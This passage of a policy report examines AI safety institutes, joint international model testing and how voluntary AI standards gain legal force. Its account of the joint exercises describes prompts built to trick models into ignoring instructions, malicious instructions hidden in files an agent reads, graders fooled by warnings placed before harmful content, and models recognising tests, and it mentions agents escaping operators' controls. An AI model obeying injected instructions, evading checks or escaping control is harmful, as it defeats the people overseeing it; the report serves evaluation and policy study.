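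The institute's leadership has been much less stable than its mandate. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the director's job after four days. The White House removed him after realising he had worked there, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. But the Commerce Department told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that it had chosen somebody else while Burns was still going through the hiring process. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Since then NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also been the institute's acting director.

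In June the administration also restricted what the institute could publish. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the institute to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order on testing before release. The order gave security agencies a leading role in testing, and some officials thought it set up a new group to do what CAISI already did. The White House had earlier made the institute take down an announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

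Both industry and Congress objected. OpenAI called for the institute to have more resources and responsibilities. On 26 June, in *CAISI Letter*, Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the institute publish where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the institute's reports had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

The halt was partial. The institute has mostly stopped publishing assessments of American models, but it still writes guidance, and on 17 July NIST released the institute's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. In the autumn, CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The uplift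 draft followed in November.

Its advice also seems to have had little effect inside government. When the administration blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June, the institute appears to have tested the technology only days before. Transformer reports that the outcome depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and that the test results had little influence. No law sets out the institute's duties or obliges federal agencies or developers to listen to it. A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the institute's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million.

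### Closer to the White House

The Associated Press wrote in November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). The story relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute.

Some people think the arrangement could make the institute more prominent and bring it more money, both of which it needs. The dispute over Anthropic's models supports this view, because the people who had tested the technology lacked the influence with the president that the decision-makers had. Britain offers some support too. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and its interim director came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to AISI. These connections have not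 stopped the institute from publishing its research or criticising leading models.

The critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter, which calls for secrecy and leaves decisions to the executive. He thought this focus overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the Commerce Department in October that it had removed explicit bans on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. His letter is mainly about census data, but it names NIST among the bodies at risk.

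On the present evidence, the critics have the better case. Britain's institute is close to the head of government and still publishes, so closeness alone is not the problem. But in the United States, the White House has already removed one director within days and stopped the institute from reporting on American models. An informal reporting line gives the White House more ways to intervene but gives the institute no right to be heard, and the extra money has not yet arrived.

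### What a standard loses when its drafter is unstable

The most immediate loss is evidence that could persuade experts from other countries, who are more likely to accept a test method if they can see its results and where it failed. If the US institute tests American models in private and publishes results on a Chinese one, these experts cannot check whether the method works equally well on both. They may also suspect that the US government chose which results to release. The institute's mandate makes this worse, because it is hard to present a text as a neutral technical contribution when its author's official task is to secure American dominance.

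Leadership turnover also makes it harder to sustain standards work. An ISO project can last three years, and somebody has to attend the meetings and explain the reasoning behind the draft. The US institute had three heads between April and July 2026. Permanent staff can carry a project through such changes, and the institute has kept some well-regarded ones, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety. But a new head may have different priorities, and experts abroad cannot be sure that an American commitment will still hold after the person who made it leaves.

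Names also cause difficulties. The institute's January draft on benchmarks was in the NIST AI 800 series, while its November draft on uplift is numbered SP 2400-801. A company that cites these documents in a contract has to keep track of both the author's name and the numbering. The term "super intelligence" is also a problem, because ISO and IEC have an agreed vocabulary for artificial intelligence and most researchers use "superintelligence" for something far beyond today's models. An American draft would probably need its central term changed before SC 42 could use it.

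Becoming a formal standard gives a text some protection from changes in national policy. After SC 42 takes over a draft, the American government cannot withdraw or rename it, and experts from other countries can keep working on it if NIST stops contributing. The zero drafts would gain this protection on submission, and ISO/IEC 42119-8 already has it. CAISI's guidelines on benchmarks and uplift, which deal most directly with the dangers that worry governments most, do not have it, so the administration that halted the model assessments can also revise or withdraw them.

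## What has the network of national institutes agreed and tested together?

Since 2024 the Network's members have run three rounds of joint tests and agreed on one guide to testing. The Network exists partly to produce test methods that several governments have worked out together. Such methods do not depend on one administration's support, and experts elsewhere have more reason to trust them.

### From Seoul to San Diego

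Gina Raimondo, then the American Commerce Secretary, announced the Network at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, TIME reported. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), its founding document was the Seoul Statement, in which governments promised to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Germany and Italy signed the statement but take part only through the European Union. Kenya became the tenth member that September. The other nine were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

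The members first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as chair. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, they chose four areas of work: safety research, testing practice, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and wider inclusion and information sharing. They also agreed to build a shared scientific basis for assessing the risks of advanced AI. Governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content.

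The members did not create an organisation. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, published shortly before the launch, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) noted that the Network had no formal procedures for admitting members or making decisions, and described it as a gathering of separate bodies. They proposed a secretariat and voting rights for core members. They also wanted the institutes to work out what a good safety framework should contain, but most of the Network's joint publications cover how to run tests.

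The Network took its present name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain also became its coordinator. The new name replaced "safety" and "institutes" with "measurement, evaluation and science". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of making trust "the foundation of progress". Neither explains why the Network dropped "safety". The most likely reason is that the British and American institutes had already removed the word from their own names.

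### Three rounds of joint tests

The agent tests had two strands with different tasks and leaders, so they take up two rows here.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | United States, UK, Singapore |
| Languages, early 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia |
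| Agents: data leaks and fraud, 2025 | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
| Agents: cybersecurity, 2025 | Two unnamed open models | 119 hacking exercises | UK, EU AI Office, Australia |

In the pilot, three institutes checked whether they would get the same score for the same model. One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three gave the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Their scores still differed. Singapore reported 89.9 percent, Britain 94.8 and the United States 96.4, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The teams then exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to the limit on the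 length of the model's answers and to how the software extracted the final answer from the text. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2. The British and American scores were still 1.6 points apart, and their error margins did not overlap.

The teams deliberately prompted the model in different ways on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. They measured its answers by F1 score, which combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) and recall (how much of the right answer it includes). The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. The Singaporean team gave four examples and got 77.5. The American team wrote detailed instructions, let the model reason before answering and got 82.7. Only the American team ran the benchmark in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba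 and Swahili, but all the worked examples were in English, which may have widened the gap.

The languages exercise tested whether two models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe prompts requesting help with crimes, copyright violations or finding private information, and prompts designed to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. People from the institutes judged whether each answer was acceptable. On average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Acceptable answers were slightly less common in most languages than in English, and the prompts designed to trick the models led to unacceptable answers most often.

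A third model graded the same answers so that the members could compare its verdicts with the human ones. The verdicts differed on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 percent in Japanese. These rates understate how often the grader missed unacceptable answers. In one set of 400 Japanese answers from each tested model, human reviewers found 81 unacceptable answers from the first model and 30 from the second. The grader missed 40 of the 81 and 19 of the 30. Often the tested model had put a warning before the harmful content, and the grader treated the warning as enough to make the answer acceptable.

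In the third exercise, the institutes tested agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. The Network released the results in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, which they published that January together with a paper on the languages exercise.

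In some tasks in the strand on data leaks and fraud, the user asked the agent to do something harmful. In others, the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. In a third group, the request was vague or risky in a way the user hadn't noticed. One agent passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and the other 23 percent. Both scores were well below those in the languages exercise, though the models and tasks were different.

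The pass rate is hard to interpret because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless job or, in some tasks, by being unable to work the tools. An agent could also seem safe only because it was incompetent. Canadian reviewers noticed that the agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at carrying them out. The reviewers expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved. The two automatic graders did worse than in the languages exercise. Depending on the language, the better one disagreed with the human reviewers on 15 to 36 percent of tasks.

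In the cybersecurity strand, three members started from the same settings and varied them one at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate far more than any setting did. Doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that this finding may not hold for stronger models, and the Network has since pointed evaluators to British research in which larger token budgets raised success rates on cyber tasks. The agents also ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate what they could do.

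The United States is not among the participants in either the languages or the agents exercise, although the cybersecurity strand used the American institute's version of one benchmark. The country had not left the Network, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists it among those at the July 2025 meeting.

### Would two institutes get the same result?

In the pilot, the institutes got close to the same result once they had shared their code and logs. Afterwards the Network mostly avoided having to reconcile separate results. Singapore ran the main tests in the languages exercise and in the strand on leaks and fraud, while the other members translated prompts and graded answers. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* recommends this common set-up as more efficient. It probably is more efficient, but it only tests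 whether people agree about an answer. A developer selling in several countries would also need to know whether two institutes, each using its own software, would give its model the same score.

The Singaporean and South Korean institutes tested AI agents together in 2026, in a joint project outside the Network's programme. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve everyday tasks, such as scheduling a meeting without revealing internal notes to outsiders. Each institute designed six of the tasks. Both tested the same three agents and used the same grading model and criteria, but each built its own test software. They counted the runs in which the agent made no mistakes and mishandled no data.

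| Agent | Singapore's tasks, run by Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run by Korea | Korea's tasks, run by Singapore | Korea's tasks, run by Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs are less than five points apart, which could easily be chance with about 60 runs in each cell. The two institutes also ranked the agents in the same order on both sets of tasks. But their results for agent B on Singapore's tasks differed by 23 points. If a regulator required an agent to complete half of its runs without fault, agent B would pass in Singapore and fail in Korea.

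Before the launch, *Safer together*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, raised the possibility that members could recognize each other's evaluations. The pilot and the Korean project suggest that the institutes would then need to share a list of tasks and a marking scheme, and also use the same software or at least understand why different software gives different scores.

### What the members agreed in San Diego

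The British institute set out the results of the San Diego meeting in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which appeared in February 2026. The members agreed on eight points:

- Evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they start.
- They should report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should decide whether they want a model's best performance or its ordinary performance, and set up the test to match.
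- They should check the quality of their work, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are short.
- They should report each evaluation separately.
- Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
- Evaluators should state how uncertain their results are and test under realistic conditions.
- They should consider how a system performs in different languages and cultures.

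Most of this is ordinary good laboratory practice, but the list is useful because some of its points address problems the members had met in their own tests. For example, the SQuAD2.0 scores had shown how much a result depends on how hard the evaluator tries to get the model's best performance.

The members left five questions open: what to do first when money and time are limited, how much to publish when a method could help somebody reproduce a dangerous capability, how flexible report templates should be, how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it, and whether evaluations should use a "risk model". A risk model explains how the ability a test measures could lead to real-world harm. It is surprising that the last question was still open, because the same ten members had agreed in San Francisco to build a common basis for risk assessment. The change of name seems to have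 accompanied a real shift towards measurement.

Three institutes later published their own answers to some of these questions, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The French institute advises evaluators to begin with the decision the results will inform, and to run light tests before expensive ones. The Canadian institute favours openness, except about material such as biological or cyber datasets and new ways around safeguards. The Singaporean institute explains how to build realistic tests of whole systems. The other members have not adopted these papers as common positions.

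### The July 2026 guide

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first best-practice document for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. They wrote it for third-party evaluators (organisations that test other people's models) and assumed that these evaluators would use existing benchmarks.

An evaluator first writes down the purpose of the test and defines the ability to be measured, such as answering graduate-level science questions. The evaluator then gives reasons to think the benchmark measures that ability. A benchmark is a poor test of scientific reasoning if a model can pass it by remembering published answers.

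An evaluator choosing a benchmark should check whether the model may have seen the questions during training. The evaluator should also read some of the questions, make sure there are enough of them, and check that the best models don't all score near the top. GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 would probably fail the last check. The institutes that used them in the pilot said so at the time, but they were studying the testing process rather than the model.

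To make results comparable, the members say evaluators should always grade different models in the same way. Evaluators may prompt the models differently if they want to know the most that each can do, since a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. By this reasoning, neither 73 nor 83 was the wrong score on SQuAD2.0, because the two scores measured different things about the model.

Finding the most a model can do is called capability elicitation. The evaluator tries different prompts and settings until the model performs as well as it can. The danger is that the evaluator ends up with a set-up that happens to suit those particular questions. To prevent this, the guide divides the benchmark into three parts with no questions in common:

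1. Two to five questions for trying things out by hand.
2. About 70 to 80 percent of the questions for tuning the prompts and settings.
3. The remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final score, which the evaluator does not look at during tuning.

On a benchmark with only 40 tasks, like one used in the cybersecurity strand, this would leave 8 to 12 for the final score. If the model solved half of them, the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), would be 14 to 18 percentage points, too large to distinguish most models. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of questions matters more. Evaluators with a small benchmark would do better to tune on fewer of its tasks.

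The advice for running the test is that evaluators should start with a small batch and keep the full records of both the tested model and the grading model. They should note the model's version, the code version, all the settings and the company that hosted the model. The host matters because some companies compress a model to run it more cheaply, which can make it less capable. Comparing a few results with the developer's published scores may reveal this. Evaluators should also report any remark that suggests the model has recognised a test, though a model may recognise one without mentioning it.

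### How much of frontier safety it covers

The guide covers only a small part of what a government would want to know about a frontier model.

| Question | How to answer it | Does the guide cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model answer expert questions about viruses or hacking? | Automated question sets | Yes |
| Can it carry out an attack by itself? | Agent evaluations | No, though many of the practices apply |
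| Can users get past its safeguards? | Red teaming | No |
| How is it inclined to behave? | Propensity evaluations | No |
| Does it help people more than an internet search would? | Human uplift studies | No |
| Is the result bad enough to delay a release? | Interpretation of results | No |

The members also left out assessments that need an expert's judgement and advice on building new tests. They chose automated tests because a new evaluator will probably run these first, and they recommend them mainly as a baseline or a screen. This is a reasonable place to start. If a model does badly on well-chosen questions about viruses even after careful elicitation, an evaluator may decide to skip an expensive uplift study. If it does well, the evaluator has to run further tests, which the guide barely covers.

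Agents are the most urgent omission, because a model that can act is much more useful to an attacker than one that only answers questions. After the Seoul meeting, UK AISI said the members would focus particularly on agents in their next round of work.

### The American draft behind it

The members openly built on one American draft, NIST AI 800-2. They used it as a guide for three of their design principles: comparability, realistic test conditions and cost control. They also refer evaluators to it for more detail on setting objectives, choosing benchmarks, adjusting settings, scoring and writing code.

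The Network's guide is for third-party evaluators, while the American draft covers most subjects in more depth and deals with some of the problems of testing agents. The Network's text uses "capability elicitation" for what NIST calls "performance optimisation". The British institute contributed the advice on splitting a benchmark into three, and Singapore contributed material on grading and the number of trials. The American text was still a first public draft when the Network cited it in July, so for much of the detail the other nine members rely on a text that may change.

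The American government has been open about its reasons for taking part. NIST said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI wanted technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It added that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network.

Little in the guide itself favours the United States, since an evaluator in Nairobi gains as much from keeping good records as one in California. The advantage is that American developers and evaluators who already follow the NIST draft will have little to change, and that the next joint text will probably start from American terms and categories. It is hard to tell how much of the draft was American to begin with, because CAISI published it several weeks after the San Diego meeting and it may contain ideas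 from other members.

The guide sets no limit on acceptable risk. Before the launch, Adan and colleagues had advised the Network to avoid that subject because it is more a question of values than of evidence.

### Standard setter, drafting room or technical club?

The Network does not set standards. It has no open procedure for outsiders to comment or object, and nobody has to follow its guide. Formal standards organisations do not treat it as a rival. ANSI, the American standards body, reported the launch in *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) and said that SC 42 leads international standards work on AI.

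The Network is more plausibly described as a place to draft material for standards, although it has no regular way of passing a text to SC 42. Adan and colleagues expected it to build agreement that formal standards organisations could then use. Singapore's proposal to ISO cited two of the joint tests, but Singapore made that proposal as a country. The guide is also not written like a standard. It often asks evaluators to "consider" something, and an auditor cannot check whether someone has considered how many trials to run.

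For now the network is a technical group in which institutes with very different budgets learn from one another's mistakes. This is useful, and the pilot alone probably taught the members more about testing than a committee would have learned from a year of comments on a draft. Parts of the guide could easily become a standard. The best candidate is the list of things to record, because the members already agree on it and an auditor could check that it was followed. A standard for testing agents would be much harder to write while one institute can score an agent at 58 percent and another can score it at 35 percent on the same tasks.

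## How does a voluntary standard become a legal duty?

Public authorities can give a voluntary AI standard legal effect in four ways, which differ in how much choice they leave a company.

| Route | Example | Legal effect | Must a company follow the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation in law | EU harmonised standards | Authorities presume that a company following the standard complies | No, but it must then prove compliance another way |
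| Official code | EU code for general-purpose AI | A company can use the code to show compliance, but gets no presumption | No, on the same condition |
| Disclosure law | California's SB 53 | A company must publish how it uses standards and keep to what it publishes | No, unless it has said that it will |
| Trade law | WTO agreement on technical barriers | A government must base its product rules on international standards | No, the duty falls on governments |

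### Citation in European law

The EU's AI Act states its requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, in general terms. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, for example, but doesn't say how to measure it. Harmonised standards are meant to supply such details. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the subject describes the procedure:

1. The Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for standards on named subjects.
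2. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Experts join through their national standards bodies, and Commission officials attend meetings but do not draft.
3. The Commission checks whether each finished text reflects the Act.
4. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Publishing the reference creates the presumption of conformity, so if a company follows the standard, an authority that suspects it of breaching the matching requirement has to prove the breach. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to show compliance by other means.

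Some manufacturers have a stronger reason to follow the standards. EU product laws sometimes let a manufacturer that applies harmonised standards assess its own product instead of using an outside assessor. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps this option only if it also applies standards covering all the AI Act's requirements for such systems. Common specifications, which the Commission can write when standards are missing, count too. A manufacturer that uses its own methods instead may therefore have to pay for an outside assessment.

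The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) allows CEN and CENELEC to build on ISO and IEC standards only if these are compatible with the AI Act's definitions, objectives and obligations. The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, was not compatible, although adopting it would have been quicker than writing a new text.

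International AI standards differ from the EU's AI Act mainly in whom they protect. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's science service, found that these standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. If a bank's software wrongly rejects loan applicants from one district, the bank loses a little business, but the applicants may lose the chance to buy a home. ISO/IEC 42001 also covers effects on people, but it leaves the organisation more freedom than the Act does to decide how much those effects matter. The brief also calls for standards that address each product, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 addresses the organisation.

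According to the brief, a document containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity. This rules out ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk, and would also rule out the Network's July 2026 guide in its present form.

JTC 21 wrote its own quality management standard, EN 18286. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, has an annex that matches its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001. A company with a 42001 certificate can probably reuse much of its paperwork, but the certificate does not give it the presumption of conformity.

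International standards can still enter European law through two agreements. The Vienna Agreement links CEN with ISO, and the Frankfurt Agreement links CENELEC with IEC. They let the European bodies adopt an international standard in full, and let both sides vote on a shared draft in parallel. Europe also influences international standards. According to the European Commission, the EU-backed programme StandICT.eu has given more than €7 million to over 900 European experts for work on standards, including in international committees. CEN and CENELEC could adopt Singapore's proposed standard on testing text generators if ISO approves it, but it would give a presumption of conformity only if the Commission accepted that it matched the Act.

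### Late standards and a postponed law

The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. That month, Euronews (2025) reported that CEN and CENELEC did not expect to finish until 2026. The Commission still issued a new request in June with a deadline of 31 August 2025, about ten weeks away, which CEN and CENELEC also missed.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called an exceptional package of measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and texts would go through fewer stages before publication. The law firm CMS reported that several members of the technical committee had warned that these changes could undermine consensus. Their concern is reasonable, but companies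 were also waiting to find out how to comply with a law that already had a start date.

In July 2026 the EU used the Omnibus to postpone two sets of rules. The rules for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The recitals of the Omnibus, which explain its purpose, give the lateness of the standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed and do not depend on when the standards appear.

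CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 that same month. It became the first standard to gain legal effect under the Act on 14 October 2026, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as part of a wider set of standards. The others were still in development on 21 October 2026, according to that day's update of European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025). They include the standards on risk management, data, human oversight and cybersecurity. A company following EN 18286 can show that it has a suitable quality management system, but not that its software is accurate or that a person can overrule it. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend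 the deadline again.

Standards organisations cannot make law, but they can have political influence. JTC 21's slow progress helped persuade the EU to postpone a large part of the AI Act. Citation also affects who can read a standard. ISO and its national members sell most of their standards, but in March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. Disclosure makes sense for texts that people may need to read to comply with the law, but it threatens the income of the organisations that write them.

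None of this work covers frontier models directly. The Commission's request covers high-risk AI systems, which may contain a general-purpose model, but it does not cover the duties of that model's developer. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. EN 18286 took about 41 months from the first request to citation. At that pace, a standard for general-purpose models requested in January 2027 would gain legal effect in mid-2030.

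### A code written outside the standards organisations

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025, with extra duties for those whose models pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". No formal standard set out such protocols when the duty began, so the EU filled the gap with the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

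Independent experts wrote the code, with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, who are expected to examine at least four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

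Its requirements for evaluations go well beyond the Network's guide. A developer must use methods suited to the risk, which may include question sets, agent tasks, red teaming and human uplift studies. The developer's testers must try as hard to bring out a dangerous capability as a realistic attacker would. The results must be reproducible, and the developer must consider whether they apply outside the laboratory. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer can show that it is similar to one already found safe, or cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer then sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks and why it considers them acceptable.

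Under the code, each developer defines and justifies its own risk levels rather than following a common limit. The AI Office can challenge the justification, which makes the code stricter than a safety framework that only the company reviews.

The first signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list.

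The duties in the Act apply whether or not a company signs the code. A company that does not sign must show that it meets them by other adequate means, and the Commission has said that such companies may receive more requests for information. For signatories, the AI Office focuses on whether they follow the code. The Commission can also consider a company's commitments under the code when setting a fine. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

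The code is weaker than a harmonised standard because following it gives no presumption of conformity. The original Act let the Commission strengthen a code by approving it through an implementing act, which gave it general validity across the EU. The Omnibus removed that power, so the Commission can now only assess whether the code is adequate and publish the result. The recitals cite the limited legal effect of such codes as the reason for the change.

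Officials have started to read the code much as lawyers read a statute. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the code's commitment on who inside a company is responsible for risk. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose, as is usual in interpreting EU law. The commitment divides responsibility into four parts: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. The report turns these into a detailed checklist. A developer could treat the checklist as optional, but that would be risky because the AI Office might use the same reading in an investigation.

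This code has more immediate influence on frontier AI than anything ISO has published, because it was ready in time, it covers the right models, and a regulator uses it. Its main weakness is that it belongs to one jurisdiction. Other countries had no vote on the text, and their companies have little reason to follow it unless they sell in Europe.

### Laws that ask which standards a developer uses

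California and New York chose a lighter method. They require large developers to explain publicly how they use standards, but they do not name a particular standard.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework that describes how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices." It must also describe how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, use outside evaluators and protect their models from theft.

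A developer could probably satisfy the clause on standards in California's law by briefly explaining which standards it considered and why it rejected most of them. The law is stricter about what the developer promises in its framework, because the developer must implement and comply with that framework. If a company wrote in its framework that it follows ISO/IEC 42001 and then quietly stopped its internal audits, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, even though neither the state nor ISO had required the company to adopt the standard. The company can change its framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

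This gives companies an incentive to promise little, so that they have fewer commitments they could break. Publication partly offsets this incentive, because customers, journalists and competitors can compare frameworks. Whether that is enough will depend on whether anyone penalises companies for vague frameworks.

SB 53 does not define a national or international standard. ISO/IEC 42001 clearly qualifies as an international one. A NIST guideline is a less certain case, though a court might well accept one as a national standard. The Network's guide is not clearly an international standard or "industry-consensus" practice, though a text from the Frontier Model Forum would clearly be the latter. A developer can cite any of these texts without much legal risk, so informal texts have a better chance of gaining legal force under SB 53 than under the AI Act. California's Department of Technology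 must also consider thresholds in international standards when it recommends changes to the law's definitions.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows the same model. Legislators then amended it to align more closely with California's law, including by requiring developers to address national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. It is due to apply from January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If two large states impose the same requirement, companies will probably prepare one response for both, and the standards and practices they cite could become common elsewhere.

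### What trade law counts as an international standard

World Trade Organization rules put pressure on governments rather than companies. Under Article 2.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a country must base its technical regulations on relevant international standards that exist or are nearly finished. It can depart from them if they would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. If a regulation follows them and pursues an aim the agreement names, such as safety, other countries will find it harder to argue that the regulation is an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

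The rule has decided disputes, including one over sardines. The European Communities reserved the name "sardines" for a single species of fish, which kept Peru from selling a related species under that name. A voluntary international food standard allowed names such as "Pacific sardines". In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru because the European regulation was not based on that standard and the Europeans had not justified departing from it.

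Whether a voluntary standard becomes a legal duty therefore depends on whether it counts as an international standard. In 2000 the WTO committee responsible for the agreement adopted six principles for writing international standards. The Network's July 2026 guide would meet few of these principles.

| Principle | What it requires | The Network's guide |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Public notice and time for comments | No open procedure for outsiders to comment |
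| Openness | Membership open to bodies from all WTO members | Ten members and no formal way to join |
| Impartiality and consensus | A fair hearing for all interests | Agreement among the members only |
| Effectiveness and relevance | A text that meets a real need | Probably met, for automated tests |
| Coherence | No needless overlap with other international bodies | Overlaps with ISO's testing work, with no formal link |
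| Development dimension | Help for developing countries to take part | Kenya belongs, but most others have no way in |

Openness is the most serious problem. In 2012 the Appellate Body considered whether a multi-country agreement on tuna fishing and dolphins could produce an international standard. It decided that the group behind the agreement was not an international standardising body, because new members could join only by invitation. By this reasoning the Network would not qualify either, however good its methods are.

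The Network could fix this by opening its membership and adding a comment procedure, but it would then work much more like ISO, with the same delays. Passing a finished text to SC 42 would be easier. Once ISO published it, a government that wrote a conflicting product rule would have to be ready to explain why.

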